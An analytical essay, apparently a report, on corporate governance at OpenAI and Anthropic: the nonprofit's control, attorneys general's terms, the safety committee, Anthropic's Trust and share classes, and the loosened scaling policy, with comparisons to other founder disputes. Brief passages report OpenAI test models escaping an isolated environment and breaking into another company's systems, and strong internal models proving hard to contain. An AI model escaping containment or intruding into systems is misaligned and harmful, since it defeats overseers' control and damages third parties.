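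The directors' remark is defensible in principle, since a charity set up to make AGI safe need not survive if its survival makes AGI more dangerous. But it was a poor argument in this case, because the staff would have resumed their work at Microsoft, outside any charity's control. OpenAI's collapse would have removed the mission's legal protection without stopping the research.

The testimony strongly suggests that the directors had a case against Altman. Their larger mistake was probably voting to remove him without knowing whether the staff would stay. They could hardly have asked without revealing the plan, a problem for any board that wants to remove a popular founder.

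### Why the attorneys general could bargain

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the corporation's shares and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge this. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, treats its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the attorney general supervises charitable assets even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

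The attorneys general had advantages that Musk lacked. They could rely on the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so neither had to show a personal stake or prove what the founders had promised one another in emails. They also acted before the change took place, so no limitation period was running against them. OpenAI was in a hurry because investors had made part of the money they promised in 2024 and 2025 conditional on a restructuring. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could therefore have been very expensive.

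Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings said the two offices had prompted this decision. Taylor (2025) wrote more mildly in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of "constructive dialogue".

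Attorneys general have interests besides a charity's mission. OpenAI's first commitment in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement it signed with Bonta's office, is to keep its headquarters in the state. Much of the preamble is about jobs and tax revenue. Both attorneys general accepted less control for the nonprofit than it had before. The table, based on the comparison by Not For Private Gain, shows what changed.

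| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit had management-level control | The nonprofit would have only a minority shareholder's votes | The nonprofit appoints the directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
| Mission and profit | The mission came first | At best, directors would balance the two | The mission alone counts in safety and security decisions, and directors balance the two elsewhere |
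| AGI | The nonprofit had the right to govern it | No such right | No such right |
| The nonprofit's financial share | About 2 percent, and all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares later |

### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special stock, called Class N, in the new company, OpenAI Group. This stock gives the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create any other stock that votes on directors.

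Other shareholders can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the others need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percent, or about nine in ten of their shares. If new share issues reduced the foundation's stake to 20 percent, they would need five in six. The foundation would choose the replacement for any director removed.

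In safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh both. The rule probably protects directors most when they stop a profitable product, because shareholders would struggle to sue them for disregarding profits they were not allowed to consider.

It is less clear how much the rule constrains directors who want to go ahead. OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", and lobbying, for example, seems to fall outside it. A director might also believe that a fast release serves the mission. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

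OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September he left, and the company made it an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, according to The Decoder. The 2025 agreements keep the committee within the nonprofit and bar its chair from the company's board. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's concerns went well beyond existential risk to the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI.

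The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. If the attorney general objects, the San Francisco courts settle disputes under the agreement. The agreement gives the state no veto, and the foundation's directors may give up the Class N stock.

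Not For Private Gain welcomed the safety terms but regretted the loss of the profit caps. It also worried about the foundation's right to extra shares, which takes effect if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, meaning a rise in valuation from about $500 billion to roughly $5 trillion. The committee's members decide when to slow the company's growth, but they also sit on the board of a foundation that would gain a great deal from rapid growth.

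### How the safety powers have worked

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The 2023 board had tried to impose them but failed.

Kolter gave better evidence at the 2026 trial, where he testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reported from the transcript. The public does not know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether they did OpenAI much harm. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet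 the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), but OpenAI presented this as its own choice.

A delay is easier to impose than a dismissal because it leaves the chief executive in place and does not threaten the value of anyone's shares, so the staff have little reason to revolt. The committee may therefore achieve more with its narrow power than the 2023 board did with its broader powers. But the agreements do not prevent employees from leaving together if a halt proves very costly.

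The committee's independence is limited. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, became the second that month, about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement. The other nine of the foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit by advocates. When the foundation considers removing a company director, most of the people deciding are therefore company directors themselves. Some also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo, for instance, owns part of the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

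The committee also seems short of staff of its own. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but they work for the company he is supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to support the committee's part-time members. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

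In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Critics asked whether the committee had known of earlier warning signs, and whether the company's managers had considered only the mission when they decided to continue testing. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. California's attorney general is also investigating.

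Outsiders cannot check much of this. In September Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and could confirm that OpenAI had kept five. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had no evidence either way, and thought that OpenAI might be breaking three, including the mission-only rule. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but the number of commitments for which it had to presume compliance is a fair measure of how little OpenAI has published.

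### The mission report and the share offering

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission should have settled some of these questions. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so critics expected the report by late October 2026, but there was no public sign of it in early December. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" without naming a date, which gives OpenAI some room to argue that the report is not yet late.

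OpenAI has also postponed its share offering. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", but the markets were not the cause, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) linked the delay to worries about safety. Money may have become a reason since then. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion privately in September at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. By 1 December it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expected to list in the first half of 2027.

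The foundation's control does not depend on its 26 percent stake in the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that it could sell the entire stake and still appoint the board. They belong to a coalition that wants US securities regulators to make OpenAI explain this to investors before it goes public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

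## Anthropic: founders who left OpenAI and wrote their own rules

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in 2021. They wrote a public purpose into the company's charter, gave an outside trust the right to elect most of the directors, and published a policy on when they would stop training more powerful models. By November 2026, when they sold shares to the public at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, they had dropped the firm promise to stop training, and the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

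### Why they left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela ran its safety and policy work. When OpenAI announced his departure in December 2020, it mentioned no disagreement and said he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. That forecast proved wrong, since Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

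Amodei has described the split as a disagreement over method. He told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group believed AI models would keep improving as developers spent more computing power on them, and that this made work on safety essential. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment or because they opposed selling products. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

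*Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, gives Microsoft a larger part in the split. Hao reports that Amodei's group discovered Sam Altman had promised Microsoft more than they had understood, which would make it harder to hold back an unsafe model, and began to doubt his honesty. In his deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever recalled a struggle for power in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman dismissed. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.

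Amodei, Altman and Sutskever now run competing companies, so each has a stake in the story, but their accounts are compatible. Amodei could have welcomed Microsoft's money and still objected to being misled about the terms, and someone who distrusted Altman and Brockman would naturally want to run research without them. The least convincing explanation is that the group left because OpenAI had become too commercial, since they soon built a commercial company themselves.

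### The charter and the Trust

The founders made Anthropic a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' returns. The wording is as loose as OpenAI's was in 2015, and it does not require Anthropic to publish anything, limit profits or stop a project.

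Listing the company made it much easier for shareholders to sue over that balance. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, plaintiffs would have needed 2 percent of the shares, worth about $19 billion. They now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. They would still struggle to win, because the legal test for directors is as lenient as before.

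In September 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law. The Trust holds a special Class T share that has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect directors. At first they could elect one of the five directors. That number would grow as time passed and the company raised money, and would reach a majority within four years. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity in the company and don't share in its profits.

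The founders regarded the Trust as an experiment, so they included an override that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic did not publish the percentages, so for three years outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could combine to abolish the Trust. A LessWrong user called loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October 2026 with its share-offering documents, along with an agreement among the founders, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

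### How the trustees have used their rights

The trustees were slow to appoint directors. They chose their first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and their second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. They added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, in April. The Trust's appointees then held four of the seven board seats, but Kreps resigned on 22 May.

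His seat was still empty in early October, when loops listed the directors. The Trust had elected three of the remaining six, and stockholders had elected the other three, including both Amodeis. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. The Trust's directors had therefore outnumbered the others for less than six weeks in the three years since Anthropic announced the Trust.

In the trustees' defence, they did not cause Kreps's resignation, which loops attributes to a conflict of interest, and a poor choice of director could do more harm than a late one. But the empty seat gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote on a board that the Trust was meant to check, so the trustees had good reason to hurry. Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the Trust's directors outvoted the others, so it is hard to say whether the delay changed any decision.

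Critics also question the trustees' backgrounds. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. A fifth seat is vacant. None of the four became known for work on AI safety. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

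The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic answers that it wants trustees with expertise in many areas, which is reasonable for people whose main job is to choose directors. But Liddell and Narasimhan, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, are not AI specialists either, so the directors who oversee safety depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. OpenAI's safety committee is chaired by a computer scientist, though it also depends on company staff.

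Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require its members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of its board. Amodei has no vote on trustees, but her seat gives the founders advance notice of each choice.

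The Trust is more separate from Anthropic than OpenAI's foundation, which shares most of its directors with the business, is from OpenAI. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its own progress against goals it chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. The report ends with a commentary from the Trust. OpenAI had not published an account of its progress by early December.

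### The five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its offering documents on 26 October 2026 and closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). The final prospectus kept the structure in the October documents. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock in the table.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
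|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
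| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N here has nothing in common with OpenAI's stock of the same name, which carries control of that company.

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom people usually count as an eighth, is not in the group. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company told The Next Web it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

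### Who wins a vote

Stockholders vote on shareholder proposals and on three of the seven directors. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. If investors proposed their own candidate for one of those three seats, the founders could defeat the candidate by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every Class A share voted in favour.

The founders can cast that vote only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the candidate in this example would win with 80 percent. The founders would still have some influence because each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

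Until the offering, investors holding preferred stock elected one director of their own, Yasmin Razavi. Shareholders now fill that seat in the general vote, so the founders can decide who sits in it.

Each director has one vote, and the Trust elects four of the seven. If those four want to delay a new model and the other three want to release it, the board delays it. The trustees cannot order the delay themselves, because they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Trust can stop company decisions, as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes, but only through the directors it elects.

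The Trust's majority is also thin. Zinner notes that one of its four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trustees have full control over only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority. If a seat falls empty and the casting vote that loops described still applies, the chief executive could again decide a tied vote.

Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4 percent, but neither can vote its shares on general matters. Anthropic still needs their computers, and it has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing. Its contracts with suppliers specify when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to press for a decision. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it could still offer the staff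 jobs when the board dismissed Altman.

### Who can remove the Trust's powers

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together but not separately, and outside shareholders cannot overrule it on their own. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that employees would receive stock to serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

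If the Trust's directors halted a profitable model and the share price fell by half, public investors might be furious, but they could not abolish the Trust. The founders might want to abolish it, but they would need the employees' support. Together, the founders and employees could strip the Trust of its powers even if the trustees and all the outside investors objected.

The new arrangement therefore protects the Trust from investors better than the 2023 clause did, but probably less well from the people who run the company. Altman's supporters at OpenAI had to threaten a mass departure to defeat their board, while a similar alliance of leaders and staff at Anthropic could defeat theirs by voting. According to Rijo, employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, and with them their vote.

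Founders and employees may understand the mission better than anyone else, and the need for employees' consent restrains the founders. But both groups would lose a lot of money if the Trust's directors stopped a valuable product. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, which reduces their personal interest. Employees who hold ordinary shares face much the same temptation as OpenAI's staff did when a lucrative share sale was at risk.

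### What happens as founders leave

The founders' special share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so it can stay in force after four departures. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it. Once only three are left, two people could therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, even if they owned very little of Anthropic, because the special share does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep.

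When the special share lapses, Class A holders will decide the general vote. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors those shares elect, and would still lack a board majority while the Trust kept its rights. The Trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

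Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission obtains the Trust's stock. KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This is a modest safeguard, since the charter requires directors to balance interests but lets them decide how.

### The promise to pause

The founders made their most specific written promise outside the charter, in the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference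 to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

Anthropic's board could rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could not veto changes, and the public had no right to sue over them. Anthropic could change its promise as easily as Google could change its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

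Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders it had to prevent from stealing its models. In February 2026 it published a third version, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety.

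Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. His argument is serious, because if the most cautious laboratory stops, the others set the pace and its safety researchers lose access to the most capable models. But Anthropic already had well-funded competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. Under the new wording, the company's own leaders decide whether both conditions are met, so nobody can easily show that they have broken the promise.

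Anthropic repeated this position when it sold its shares. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in the filing that it must use AI to speed up its own AI research or lose to competitors.

### The staff's doubts in November 2026

On 24 November, four days after the offering closed, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic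 replied that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic was right that a dangerous model can do harm without being on sale. The 2023 policy reflected this concern by covering training as well as release. But the word "might" does not commit Anthropic to anything, and the employees' special stock gives them a vote only on limited matters. Employees who want training to stop have to persuade their managers, appeal to the directors or resign. The directors the Trust elects could order a halt if they held all four seats and voted together, but the founders and the rest of the staff could then vote to remove the Trust's powers.

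## How founding understandings held or lapsed across the cases

The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What the founders understood | Where they wrote it | Who could enforce it | Route tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGR and HGS | Scientists would publish after a delay, and HGS would sell the results | A 1992 contract, though Venter's wider assurances stayed outside it | Either party to the contract | Negotiated separation | TIGR gave up $38 million and could publish freely |
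| craigslist | Listings would stay mostly free | In no binding document | Newmark and Buckmaster, with 71.6 percent of the votes | Defensive share measures, then lawsuits | A court cancelled two of three measures, and listings stayed mostly free |
| Wikipedia | Volunteers expected no advertising, but the founders had never promised this | Nowhere, though a free licence allowed copying | Nobody | Fork | No advertising, and a foundation took over |
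| Ethereum | The network would be free, open and decentralised | The Foundation's 2014 mission | The Swiss supervisor on paper, developers and users in practice | Removal of two founders, later a fork | The Foundation prevailed, and the ledger split |
| Zcash | A public-serving body would own the company | Bootstrap's charitable status | Bootstrap's board and state officials | Board vote, then mass resignation | The charity sold the wallet to its former staff |
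| DeepMind | No military use, and outside oversight of AGI | Reportedly an unpublished agreement, at least for AGI | Unclear once Google owned the laboratory | Private talks and a threat to leave | Google refused independence and now sells AI to the military |
| OpenAI | An open nonprofit would keep AGI out of any one person's control | A loosely worded certificate and emails | Directors and attorneys general, and possibly donors | Lawsuit, dismissal of the chief executive, state review | Musk sued too late, the board backed down, and the states won safety terms |
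| Anthropic | Safety would come before speed | The charter, the Trust agreement and a scaling policy | The Trust's directors, unless founders and employees overrule them | No public challenge | The company dropped its promise to pause, but the Trust remains |

The two understandings that survived best were free listings at craigslist and a Wikipedia without advertising, though neither was in a binding document. Newmark and Buckmaster had enough votes to keep craigslist's listings free, and Wikipedia's volunteers could take the articles elsewhere if the site adopted advertising. Anthropic's promise to pause was far more specific, but the company could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Written commitments helped most when they gave an outsider the power to object. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated its purpose vaguely, but two attorneys general could enforce that purpose.

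### Money as the trigger

In Hart's theory of incomplete contracts, a founder's purpose is most at risk when the organisation is short of money. Several cases fit this theory. Venter accepted HGS's terms because NIH would not pay for large-scale sequencing, Bomis considered advertising after laying off most of its staff, and OpenAI's founders quarrelled over its structure after deciding that donations could not pay for AGI.

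craigslist does not fit, since none of eBay's $32 million went to the company. The trouble began because a buyer would pay millions for shares that Newmark had thought worthless. At Zcash, the offer for the wallet came when the price of the currency had just more than doubled. A windfall can therefore strain an understanding as badly as a shortage. But nearly every successful technology project goes through a shortage or a windfall at some point, so money does not explain why only some founders end up fighting.

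### Legal form, staff and assets

Nonprofit status did not decide the outcomes. craigslist stayed nearly free as an ordinary company, while OpenAI's nonprofit moved almost all its staff and intellectual property into a business. Legal form did affect who could intervene. California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because it was a charity, but no official had similar power over DeepMind, a Google subsidiary.

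Control of the staff and the assets explains more. Venter kept his laboratory because HGS had never owned it, and Altman returned because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him. DeepMind is the exception, because many of its employees were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, yet the founders' threat to leave brought them better pay instead of independence. This is probably because DeepMind's staff would have had to leave their code and computers with Google, while staff at the other organisations could continue the same work elsewhere. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models, and Zcash's code was open source.

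### Waiting, and leaving to compete

Musk waited too long to sue. His claim against Microsoft had a separate cut-off date of 14 November 2021, according to The American Bazaar. By contrast, the attorneys general began their reviews before OpenAI changed its structure, and eBay sued within four months of craigslist's defensive measures.

Musk delayed for much the same reason he had no contract. When Gonzalez Rogers asked in 2025 why he had given tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

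Venter also waited, for nearly five years, and the delay helped him because by 1997 TIGR had public grants to support it and HGS no longer needed TIGR's sequencing. Delay can strengthen someone whose alternatives are improving, though it is dangerous for someone who depends on a court. Musk had already given his money, so the others needed him less each year.

In the Wikipedia, Ethereum, Zcash and OpenAI cases, people who lost an argument built rivals. They could then work on their own terms, but this rarely returned the original organisation to its founding understanding. For example, OpenAI took another $2 billion from Microsoft in 2021, soon after Amodei's group left. The likeliest exception is the Spanish Wikipedia fork, which seems to have helped keep advertising off Wikipedia later. Threatening to leave was more effective at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff got what they wanted without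 leaving.

eBay launched Kijiji, a rival to craigslist, while it was still a craigslist shareholder, and the launch turned a private disagreement into an open fight. When one party starts a rival business, the other can also question its motives. OpenAI accused Musk of "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its employees for an AI business of his own. According to Law360, the jurors never reached that defence.

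### Control or mission

Some of the evidence suggests that these disputes were about control and money, and that people spoke of the mission because it sounded better. But a desire for control does not settle the question, because a sincere founder also has good reason to want it. When an agreement has gaps, whoever has the right to decide also decides what the mission means. At OpenAI, control was itself part of the mission. Michigan Public reported that the founders had been worried about AI falling under the control of one person or one profit-making company.

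Choices in which the mission conflicted with control or money are more revealing. Someone who objects to a change on principle should still object when they would be in charge of it, and should be willing to give up money or power to prevent it. Private records from the time are also better evidence than testimony given years later, when witnesses have something to protect.

Of these cases, OpenAI has the best available private records because Musk's lawsuit made them public. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk discussed how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He thought it could be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company, and said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". His court filing had quoted him as wanting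 OpenAI to remain essentially philanthropic but left out the part about changing its form. Soon after the call, he set up a public benefit corporation for OpenAI.

The same post shows how Brockman ranked his and Sutskever's options that November. Their first choice was a public benefit corporation with suitable control, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something of their own. He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit on terms that included two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time and another not to recruit its staff. They never accepted those terms.

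Each side seems to have most wanted a company it controlled, then a nonprofit, and least wanted a company the other side controlled. They would have had these preferences if they were struggling for power, but also if each sincerely trusted only itself with AGI, so the notes do not rule out a dispute over mission. The notes do make it hard to believe that either side thought the nonprofit form was essential. OpenAI chose these extracts to defend itself and added its own commentary, but Musk's side had used the same notes as evidence against Brockman.

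The other founders were also inconsistent about Musk's power. Brockman and Sutskever had proposed giving him a bare majority of the shares and taking 11 percent each, according to Local News Matters. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that the founders had also considered giving him almost complete control over the company's operations. They therefore came to object to "unilateral absolute control" during the talks. The objection may still have been sincere, since people often discover what they object to when they see the terms.

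Money is harder to rule out as a motive. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman at the trial why he had not given most of his earnings to the nonprofit. Brockman's stake in OpenAI did not exist in 2017, so keeping it does not prove that he acted for money then, but he cannot point to a sacrifice as Newmark can. Newmark and Buckmaster declined revenue for years, and Newmark has since put his shares into a nonprofit. Newmark did take $8 million from eBay, and he kept control of the site throughout the dispute, so his record is better evidence of his attitude to money than of his attitude to power.

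Venter gave up HGS's funding to publish sooner, but when he ran Celera he sold drug companies early access to its data. At DeepMind, the founders asked for independence and then accepted more pay to stay. They might have cared more about the money, or they might have thought that leaving would put Google's most powerful AI in worse hands. Either motive would have led them to stay, so their decision is weak evidence about their motives.

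The Ethereum and Zcash records are too thin to decide the question. Accounts of the 2014 meeting in Zug are mostly from memory, and some come from people who gained or lost posts there. For Zcash, it would help to know whether the staff would have joined a buyer in which they owned nothing, or would have paid a price set by an independent valuer. Deloitte declined to value the wallet, and the final price is secret. At Anthropic, the clearest evidence would come from a decision by the Trust's directors to stop a valuable product, because the founders and employees would then have to either accept the decision or use their votes against the Trust.

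### What founders give up to keep control

Noam Wasserman, a scholar of entrepreneurship, has collected data on thousands of American start-ups. In *The founder's dilemma* (2008), he argued that founders usually have to choose between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give shares and power to partners, employees and investors tend to build more valuable companies, but often lose their jobs as chief executive. In a recorded talk, *Founder's Dilemmas*, he said that almost half of founders had been replaced about four years in, and three-quarters of those had been fired.

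In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) measured the trade-off between founders' control and company value, using surveys of 6,130 private technology and life-science companies from 2005 to 2012. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He compared this score with the company's valuation just before its latest funding round, adjusting for factors such as company age and investor type.

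Wasserman's estimates imply that each extra point of founder control went with a valuation about 15 percent lower when he followed the same companies over time, and about 18 percent lower across the whole sample. He reported 17.1 and 22 percent, which are somewhat too high because his estimates are falls of 0.158 and 0.199 in the logarithm of the valuation. The effect is large, and it was stronger in companies at least three years old.

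Founders kept less control if venture capitalists had joined the latest round, which fits the view that outside money puts a founder's purpose at risk. But Wasserman found no significant difference in the trade-off between control and value in industries that need a lot of capital, where he had expected it to be strongest. His tests also do not establish which way the effect runs, since investors may demand more board seats in companies that already look promising. Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies he invited each year responded.

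His data also cannot separate a desire for control from commitment to a mission. A founder who keeps control of the board to keep listings free gets the same score as one who enjoys being in charge. The first founder may reasonably accept a valuation 15 percent lower.

Some founders learn the trade-off by losing control of a company. Wasserman describes Lew Cirne, who gave investors three of the five board seats at his software company, Wily Technology. The board replaced him, and his successor led the company to a $375 million sale. Cirne funded his next company himself for as long as he could and kept control of its board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a different grievance, but they too were careful about who would hold the votes.

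### How quickly founders agree

Wasserman also studied, with the economist Thomas Hellmann, how 1,367 high-technology founding teams divided their shares. Hellmann's *How To Divide Founder Equity* (2021) reports that 32 percent of the teams split the shares equally and 42 percent reached an agreement within a day. Teams that quickly agreed to an equal split had less success raising outside money, but teams that reached an equal split after long negotiations did not have this disadvantage. Hellmann thinks a quick agreement is a sign that founders are avoiding a difficult conversation.

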